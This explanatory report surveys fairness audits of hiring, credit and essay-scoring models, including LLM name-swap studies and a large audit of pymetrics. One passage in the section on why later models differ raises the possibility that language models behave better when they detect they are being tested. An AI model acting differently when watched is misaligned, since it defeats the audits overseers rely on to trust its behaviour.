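US law can hold a company liable for adverse impact if another practice would serve its purpose with less impact. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should therefore have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model in employment, housing or credit. Developers already test many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so comparing selection rates as well adds little work. Rejected applicants rarely have the data or expertise to search for alternatives themselves. The proposal would also require a company to record why it stopped searching.

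The online lender Upstart let an outside monitor check its model for racial gaps in approvals and search for alternatives that narrowed them. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white applicants. It then tested different subsets of the input features and different model settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps whose accuracy was within the margin of uncertainty for the original. Upstart declined to adopt the approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never agreed on how close two models must be to count as equally accurate. The work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

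A common objection is that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, consider a developer who repeatedly retrains a model with random variations and keeps the one with the smallest gap. They propose stopping when:

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training it ÷ value of a one-unit reduction

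The gains shrink quickly, because after 60 random models the chance that the next will be the best so far is only 1 in 61. On credit and housing data, each extra model after about 60 reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. This answers the objection for random retraining, but a company can't use it to decide how long to spend looking for better features or a better target.

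A more serious problem is that a small gap may be luck. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, and tested each on ten random splits. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20%, compared with 9–11% for the others. But on its best split, its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only that split would appear to have chosen the fairest model.

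Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the improvement carried over to new data. They took 100 randomly varied models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap on another set. On a large income dataset, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's, depending on the type of model and search. On a smaller German credit dataset, the chosen model's gap was not reliably smaller than average, and it was the smallest of the 100 only about 1% of the time, no better than picking a model at random. Even a company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for that.

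Chance can also mislead a court, because someone suing a company can nearly always build a model that beats the company's on existing data by fitting those data closely enough. Laufer and colleagues would therefore require evidence that an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better in future. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists.

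The law also limits how developers can use race and sex. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions doesn't stop developers from choosing a model by its effect on racial groups. The ruling concerned decisions about individuals, they say, whereas a developer who compares two models' selection rates decides nothing about any applicant on the basis of race. They accept that some other techniques, such as training a model to equalise selection rates, could raise legal concerns. Upstart's monitor avoided methods that gave the model applicants' race or used a separate model for each group. To compare selection rates, a company must still record or estimate each applicant's race and sex. It can keep this information out of the model, but it can't make the comparison if it deletes the information entirely.

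## Language models that score essays and job applications

A developer who trains a model can build several versions and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. Exam boards that mark essays by machine can still do this because they train their scoring engines on their own examiners' marks. An employer that passes résumés to a general-purpose language model has much less scope to do this, because another company chose the training text and trained the model.

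### Engines that copy human markers

Essay-scoring engines are trained on essays that people have already scored. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the engine used in the state's reading and writing tests. It measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning, and a model converts them into a score. Two human raters had scored each training essay, so the developers fitted one model to the first rater's scores and another to the second's, then combined the two. In spring 2024, about 72% of 9.7 million answers kept the engine's score. Human raters scored the rest, which included a random tenth of all answers and those the engine had scored with low confidence.

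An essay-scoring model is trained to predict markers' judgements, which stand in for the quality of the writing. Individual markers' quirks have little effect because they partly cancel out, but a habit that many markers share remains in the training data. If most markers take half a point off essays with features of a particular dialect, even where the marking rules don't require it, the model learns to give essays with those features lower marks.

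Testing bodies check their engines mainly by comparing machine scores with human ones:

standardised mean difference = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives the commonly used limits. The difference should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It should be at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers.

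As with England's exam formula, errors can cancel out in an overall average. If a machine scores one group 0.2 standard deviations too high and another group of the same size 0.2 too low, the overall difference between machine and human scores is zero. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans Scoring Systems and the Risk of Bias* therefore recommends calculating the difference within each group and collecting extra essays from small groups. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.8, the difference for a group with 100 essays has a margin of error of about 0.12, nearly as large as the limit.

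Texas applied the 0.15 limit separately to girls, boys, Black students, Latino students, white students, students from poorer families, and students learning English. Every question met it in every group, and the average difference for each type of question was never more than 0.05. One of the eight two-point questions missed a separate target for exact agreement among boys, and one missed it among students learning English.

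### What agreement with markers leaves out

These results are good evidence that the Texas engine scores the groups as its human markers do. Like calibration, though, the check treats the recorded judgements as correct, so an engine that is fairer than the markers can fail it. Suppose markers score one group's essays 0.3 standard deviations lower than they deserve. An engine that reproduces this bias would pass, but one that scores the essays correctly would be flagged as too generous because its scores for the group would be 0.3 standard deviations above the markers'.

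Casabianca and colleagues explore a stricter measure, which compares the machine's score with the "true score", meaning the average mark an essay would get from many human raters:

proportional reduction in error = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score ÷ variance of the true scores)

This measure can expose problems that the usual figures miss. One reported test question had a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised difference of 0.01, both well within the limits, but scored only 0.25 out of 1 on this measure. However, the measure corrects only for random differences between raters, so any habit they all share becomes part of the true score.

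### Writers with different first languages

Researchers have started to run similar checks on language models. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 after further training on 480 marked essays. The 12,100 test essays came from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and were written by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had put each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the same band 78% of the time.

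Within each band, however, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher marks than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was between 0.21 and 0.33 points on a scale that runs to 5. Of the essays that human raters had put in the low band, the model moved 52% of the European group's to a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers 0.34 standard deviations below the average for their band and Spanish speakers 0.11 above it.

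Gayed offers two explanations. The European writers may have written better essays than East Asian writers in the same band, since the bands are wide. Or the model may reward sentence patterns and ways of organising an argument that come from a writer's first language. The study's figures make the first explanation plausible. The more often speakers of a language reached the high band, the more generously the model tended to score them, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. A group with many high-band essays will probably have more essays near the top of the other bands too. But a model that had learned to associate German speakers' English with high marks would produce the same pattern. The human raters' exact marks would help separate the two explanations, but the public dataset gives only the bands.

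Other studies used models that had instructions but no extra training on marked essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) compared a model's scoring errors with its predictions of the writer's first language. When the prediction was correct, the errors were larger for non-native writers than for native writers, and when it was wrong, they were smaller. This could be because the model identified non-native writers and marked them differently, or because the essays that are easiest to identify contain unusual phrasing that makes them hard to mark. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), seven of eight models showed little difference in error between Asian and other writers, or between younger and older ones. The exceptions were commentaries and suggestions, two of the types of writing tested, where some models'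 error rates differed by up to 5%.

### What an employer can inspect

A general-purpose model gets most of its associations from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its developer then changes how it behaves through *post-training*, for example by showing it good answers and rewarding the kind of response the company prefers. The employer, or a software vendor, adds a prompt with instructions and perhaps a rubric listing the qualities to look for. The software also sets the order in which the model processes the candidates.

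Bias can enter at any of these points. An employer can read its own prompt and rubric and shuffle the candidates, but it usually can't see the pretraining text or find out which answers the developer rewarded. If it buys a finished screening product, it may not see the prompt either. The model may also be retired after the employer has tested it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had to leave GPT-3.5 out of its last experiment for this reason.

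Telling the model to be fair is an unreliable remedy for bias. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### From favouring White names to favouring Black ones

Most of the evidence on hiring comes from paired tests, which give a model versions of an application that differ only in details such as the name. Several early tests found the same preferences that researchers had long documented in human recruiters. According to Keita and colleagues, An and others found in 2024 that language models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails. In the same year, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to jobs and found that they favoured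 female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. But the early results conflicted. In a later test on roughly 361,000 résumés, a GPT model favoured women but marked Black men down.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same test in June 2026. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job adverts, which produced 24,024 pairs of applications per model. The applications in each pair differed only in the candidate's name, which was distinctively White in one and distinctively Black in the other. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no.

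race gap = (pairs where only the White version got a yes − pairs where only the Black version did) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in May 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap favours White or male names, and a negative gap favours Black or female names.

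| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for testing many models. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points.

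Results from the later models are consistent enough to show that a preference for White and male names is no longer the usual result of this test. The evidence that the preference reversed is weaker, because only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. Gao and colleagues also suggest that models are now moving towards neutrality, since OpenAI's went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to showing no clear gap. Anthropic's small models moved away from neutrality on race, from no significant gap in Claude 3 Haiku to a 0.70-point preference for Black names in the later Claude Haiku 4.5.

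### Salaries and written recommendations

In November 2026, Keita and colleagues reported that language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same résumé. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model, estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. A different DeepSeek model had favoured women when asked whether to call an applicant.

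The male and female versions differed in more than the name. They had the same work history, education and skills, but a man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead" where a woman was "empathetic" and a "people manager". In a further experiment with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues combined male names with the female wording and the reverse, which splits the gap into two parts:

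total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of wording

For DeepSeek in the role of an ordinary recruiter, this was 1.47% + 1.03% = 2.50%. For GPT-4o mini it was −0.41% + 1.03% = 0.62%, though the −0.41% was too small to tell apart from zero. Male-style wording raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. A male name raised it for three models in the ordinary role, but only for Llama in the expert role.

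An employer could defend some of the wording effect, since technical leads may well earn more than people managers. But if men and women with the same record tend to describe themselves differently, the wording is a proxy for sex, as part-time work was in the earlier example.

The same models also wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences for each candidate, like the note a recruiter attaches when forwarding an application. The women's versions had a larger share of adjectives about warmth and a smaller share about assertiveness. Summaries of medical or social-care notes carry a similar risk, because the next person to make a decision may read only the summary.

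Those differences came mostly from the source text. When the wording stayed the same, changing the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where it made the man sound slightly less assertive. Changing the wording had much larger effects. In the ordinary-recruiter role, Mistral used 5.3 percentage points fewer warm adjectives after reading male-style wording than female-style wording. The gap was still 2.1 points when the researchers ignored the words they had inserted, so the model was not only repeating them.

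If the same holds for care records, a summary will repeat the way nurses or social workers described a person, and an audit that swaps only names will find little wrong. But counting adjectives would not reveal the most harmful fault in a care summary, which is leaving out something the person needs.

### Order, ties and the form of the answer

Asking a model to compare candidates raises problems that don't arise when it judges them one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

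When the models had to rank four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, they declared a tie every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. These ties therefore provide little evidence of how a model treats race when real candidates differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by ranking candidates of varying quality and rotating the names among them. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal. Rewording the prompt made a difference of 0.01 points to Black applicants' ratings when Black and White names were attached to the same applications. An initial comparison had suggested a drop of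 0.32 points, but in that sample the Black names were attached to different applications from the White ones.

Order mattered far more in another November study. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote 14 basic résumés for jobs in India, then removed required qualifications from some copies and added desirable ones to others. Four models had to pick the better of two résumés. All four picked the better one more often when it came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra by 58% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 45%. When the better résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time.

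The two studies differ on which position has the advantage, so an employer can't correct for it with a fixed rule. The employer can instead show the model each pair in both orders and average the results. Otherwise, the position effect can favor some groups over others. For example, if the software lists applicants alphabetically by surname and some ethnic groups have more surnames near the start of the alphabet, those groups will gain or lose every time.

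Asking a model for a score rather than a yes-or-no answer can also change the result. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but when asked for a yes-or-no answer, it still shortlisted the applicant every time. Scores reflect real differences better, but the same score can mean different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that keeps a cut-off of 60 when it changes models will therefore change its standard without meaning to.

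A rubric that covers one qualification at a time is easier for people to check, but the model still has to read the résumé correctly. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for missing ones ranged from 26% to 87%. Errors in this kind of reading would also limit the rubric embeddings tested on admissions files.

Roy and colleagues found no significant difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other Indian surnames. In a separate test with names linked to American ethnic groups, they found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra, one of the four models tested. That model gave the same résumé for a job as an orthopaedic surgeon a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. With a cut-off of 80, most of the first group would fail and most of the second would pass.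 An employer that relied on the average of all four models could miss this difference.

### Why later models might favour different groups

Gao and colleagues think post-training caused the reversal. They suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated preferences from its pretraining text, and that developers trained later models so hard against discrimination that the models began to favour the groups at risk of it. The models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, which is consistent with a common cause, but the study did not test this explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that every gender bias it detected in six models favoured women, and it proposes the same hypothesis, also without direct evidence. It suggests testing this by comparing a model before and after post-training.

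*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models whose developers had released versions from both before and after post-training. Each version chose between two applicants 121,600 times, with the order of the applicants balanced. Post-training moved the models towards Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The average shift on race was close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which had favoured White applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points before post-training and showed little preference afterwards. The shift towards women fell from 1.1 to 0.5 points without one outlier, Nemotron Nano 3, but remained significant.

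Post-training therefore explains a large change in some models and very little in others. Nemotron Nano 3 already favoured women by 3.3 points before post-training, so some of the preference came from earlier. The age results are also hard to explain as a general overcorrection, because post-training made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose older applicants. Eight of the ten models moved in that direction, Granite 4 by 10 points. Developers may have trained against race and sex discrimination and overlooked age. For the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to the stage in which the models learn from example answers. That stage also improved the models' ability to match applicants' qualifications to the job more than any other stage did.

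Models might also behave better because they detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models the purpose of an obvious comparison, 89% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias, compared with 2% for the disguised comparisons. Yet the disguised comparisons revealed no significant demographic gap either. Test detection is also a less likely explanation for the results of Gao and colleagues, whose models were given one application at a time.

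The best-supported explanation is that several causes contribute, in proportions that differ between models. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the before-and-after comparison on most leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the earlier versions.

### Why a small gap can matter

A gap of two percentage points can affect many people. If a model shortlists 56% of one group and 54% of another, the impact ratio is 0.96, far above the four-fifths threshold. But for every million applications from the second group, the model shortlists 20,000 fewer people than it would at the first group's rate. The same gap is also a larger relative difference when few applicants are selected. In the field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan that inspired many of these audits, the callback rate was only about 6.5% for Black names, so a gap of about 3.2 points meant that White names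 got 50% more callbacks.

The number of employers using similar models also matters. Human recruiters' prejudices vary from company to company, so an applicant whom one employer treats unfairly may do better at the next. Bone and colleagues counted applicants as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model had decided by tossing a coin, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

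Most of that increase arose because the models agreed more about qualifications, which many employers would welcome. But the models also shared a bias against older applicants, excluding 20.1% of those over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40, even though both groups had the same mix of skills and experience. These figures come from fairly small models choosing between invented applicants, so they can't be used to estimate how many real people are shut out. But they show that an employer testing only its own model would miss part of the harm, because an older applicant's chances also depend on which models other employers use.

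## Audits that compare results between groups

Most of the hiring tests above used invented applicants. An *outcome audit* instead compares the recommendations a tool has made about real people in different groups. The auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, but doesn't need to see the model or its training data.

### Choosing what to compare

An auditor first has to choose which decision to study. pymetrics, the company that used its clients' own employees as examples of success, gave every applicant a score and normally recommended those above 0.5. Some of its clients divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend". If an employer interviews only the highly recommended, an audit that compares how often each group scores above 0.5 does not show how often each group gets an interview.

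The choice of groups can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black men and 60% of white women, but only 40% of Black women and 40% of white men. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. Only a comparison that combines race and sex shows that Black women have an impact ratio of 0.67 relative to white women.

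The auditor must also decide whether to count applications or people. A person who applies for ten jobs counts ten times in a tally of applications. If the tool screens for many jobs, the auditor can test each job separately or combine the results for all of them, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

In 1978, US agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines' *four-fifths rule* treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove that a selection procedure is illegal, because an employer can defend the procedure by showing that it measures something the job requires.

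With few applicants, a ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck. Auditors therefore add a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this version:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups had equal chances of being selected, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

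For the tool in the first example, which recommends 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, z is 1.99, so the gap is just significant. With 15 of 50 men and 9 of 50 women, the ratio is still 0.6, but z is only 1.40, so the gap is not significant. With very large groups, even a small gap can be significant. If the tool recommends 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z is 4.5 even though the ratio is 0.98. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, argues that significance tests have little practical value with datasets this large, and that courts should judge more flexibly whether a correlation is meaningful. Bommasani and colleagues dealt with the problem by counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also significant.

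### Testing many jobs at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 jobs for a gap between two groups will find about 50 significant gaps even if the tool treats both groups identically. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows for this. The auditor calculates a p-value for each job, which is the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, and ranks the m jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest. The auditor then finds the last job in the ranking that satisfies:

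p-value ≤ (rank ÷ m) × 0.05

That job and all those ranked above it count as significant. Suppose six of ten jobs have p-values below 0.05: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045. The limits for these six are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so four jobs remain significant after the correction. The method is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of flagged jobs on average. It also misses some real gaps, so a regulator choosing which employers to investigate might reasonably look at the uncorrected list.

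### Comparing errors when outcomes are known

Selection rates don't show whether a tool rejected the wrong people, and an employer usually can't find out because of selective labels. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the hiring study, recommends letting a few rejected applicants through at random, which helps here too.

Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It hires everyone the tool recommends, plus a random tenth of the people the tool rejects:

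| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, succeeded | 450 (75%) | 320 (80%) |
| Rejected by the tool | 400 | 600 |
| Hired anyway, at random | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, succeeded | 12 (30%) | 30 (50%) |

Scaling up the random tenth gives an estimate of 120 capable people among group A's rejected applicants and 300 among group B's. The false negative rate is therefore 120 ÷ 570, or 21%, for group A and 300 ÷ 620, or 48%, for group B. The recommendations also fail a calibration check, because among people with the same recommendation, members of group B did better than members of group A. Selection rates alone would have shown an impact ratio of 0.67, but not that group B was slightly stronger.

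A single job rarely has enough applicants for this. The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, of which the software would reject about 1,000. A random 5% of the rejected applicants would be about 50 people, and if an auditor divided them by race, some groups would have only two or three members.

### How pooling hides a gap

An auditor short of data may be tempted to add different jobs together. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

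| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, against B | 3.3 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71, against A | 3.4 |
| Both jobs | 150 of 300 (50%) | 170 of 300 (57%) | 0.88, against A | 1.6 |

The tool's results for each job fail the four-fifths rule by a significant margin, but the pooled ratio passes and the pooled gap isn't significant. The pooled figures don't show that the tool rejected 70% of group B's applicants for job 1. Those applicants don't benefit when the tool favors other members of their group who applied for job 2.

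Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap even when no other job has a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose a tool screens for ten jobs of equal size. It selects 50% of each group in nine of them, but in the tenth it selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.5 in the tenth job but 0.95 when all ten jobs are pooled.

### Four million applications

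Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them in North America and many very large. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not change or block its findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and generosity. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from randomly chosen people who had played the games before. The software then recommended applicants who played like the employees. On average, it recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. The researchers treated the other 41.8% as rejected because employers received too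 many applications to read all those the software didn't recommend.

When they pooled all the applications, pymetrics passed. The software had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results. But the Uniform Guidelines apply to each job separately, and the results for separate positions were different:

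| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The last column shows the share of each group's applications that went to positions showing adverse impact against that group after the correction. There were 39,986 such applications from Black applicants and 115,317 from Asian applicants. At least one such position drew applications from 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, when it is the share of their applications.

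If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. That is 29 of every 100 applications from Black people for those positions and 25 of every 100 from Asian people. Both shortfalls are far larger than the pooled gap of about six percentage points.

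The researchers explain the difference with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, and Bana told Smith that this was roughly the pattern they found. Opposite biases cancelling out appears to be only part of the explanation, since the table shows just four positions with adverse impact against white applicants. Many positions with small gaps probably diluted the few with large ones. Pooling by type of occupation hid the problem almost as much as pooling all positions. Only one category, architecture and engineering, fell below the four-fifths threshold, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it contained no more than ten tested positions for either group.

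### Why the vendor's own checks missed it

pymetrics had tried to prevent this. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe how the company tested every new model on a "bias set" of past players who had stated their race and sex. If any group's pass rate was below four-fifths of the highest, the company retrained the model, and if no version passed, it released none. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues inspected the source code, confirmed that it did this, and failed to get a biased model past the test using deliberately distorted data. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to their university, which it paid in full before seeing the results, and they kept the right to publish whatever they found.

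Both studies can be right, because they examined different people. The bias set was a random sample of past players, while the later study used the people who applied for each position. If Black and white applicants for a banking job in London play the games differently, but Black and white past players in general do not, a model can pass on the bias set and fail in use. Chance may also have contributed, because a search for a model with a small gap can select one that scores just above 0.8 on one sample but below it on the next. Bommasani and colleagues did not test either explanation.

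Staff would have caught the problem if they had applied the company's written procedure to real applicants and acted on the results. The procedure was to select the data for one position and location, calculate the ratios, test their significance and repeat the process for every other position. pymetrics also said it rechecked its models on real applicants each year, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit those checks.

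The audit that employers published, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), pooled pymetrics's 2022 data across all the models of employers with a presence in New York City. It was prepared for the city's audit law and reported ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, with an overall opinion of "PASS". The auditors checked pymetrics's calculations, partly by inspecting samples of the data, but did not run the comparison themselves.

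Two tables in the published summary give inconsistent counts of men and women. One lists 197,821 men and 250,692 women. The other divides the same applicants by both race and sex, and its counts add up to 237,416 men and 186,071 women. The second table can't contain more men than the first, so someone probably swapped the labels in one of them. If so, one table reports the wrong sex as having the higher selection rate. The gap between men and women was small, with a ratio of 0.975, but the mistake wasn't caught in an independent audit.

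Bana said buyers tend to take such an audit at face value. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The same people rejected repeatedly

In the pymetrics records, 10% of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them, and neither were 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed rates.

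Some of this has simple explanations. pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so an applicant who played badly once carried those results into later applications. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer, so a person who applied to two employers sharing a model got the same score from both.

The figure for ten applications is less reliable than the figure for four. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 of them. By comparison, 35,712 people applied for exactly four, and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation.

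It is less certain that the software caused the repeated rejections. Human recruiters also tend to agree about weak applicants, and people who keep being rejected submit more applications. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with a field experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if each company decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removes the main reason for recruiters to agree. The comparison therefore shows little about how often human recruiters would all reject the same real person. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and that this weakens their finding on repeated rejection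 but not the one on race.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Of the 939 applicants with usable results, each passed at least 52. When the researchers limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had tried, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Even people whom the software kept rejecting therefore met its standards for some jobs, but they had to apply much more widely to find one.

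### What a gap in results leaves unexplained

An outcome audit can show that a gap exists without showing why. Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, said in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that they did not know what was causing the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them inflate balloons, and someone who has been poor may treat risk differently from someone who has not. Bana also suspects that the employees used as examples were mostly from the same groups. A third possibility is that an employer recruited more widely in one group than another, so the applicants differed before anyone played a game. These causes call for different remedies, but an auditor cannot tell them apart from selection rates alone.

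None of these studies tested whether the games predict good work. Wilson and colleagues excluded the question from their audit, saying that as computer scientists they were not qualified to answer it, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance. If the scores predict performance well, an employer may be able to defend some of the gaps between groups. If they don't, applicants lost opportunities for no good reason, even for positions where the groups had equal selection rates.

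The study covers one vendor, and its data end in 2022, before employers began to use the current generation of language models. It also applies an American standard to applicants from many countries. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, while 54% listed no country, and the most common city was London. The gaps are real wherever the applicants live, but US law doesn't cover every position in the data.

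Audits can also miss gaps when groups are small. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Even with 30 people in each of two groups and selection rates near 50%, a gap has to reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. With groups this small, an audit would usually miss a tool that selected 50% of one group and 35% of the other, a ratio of 0.7.

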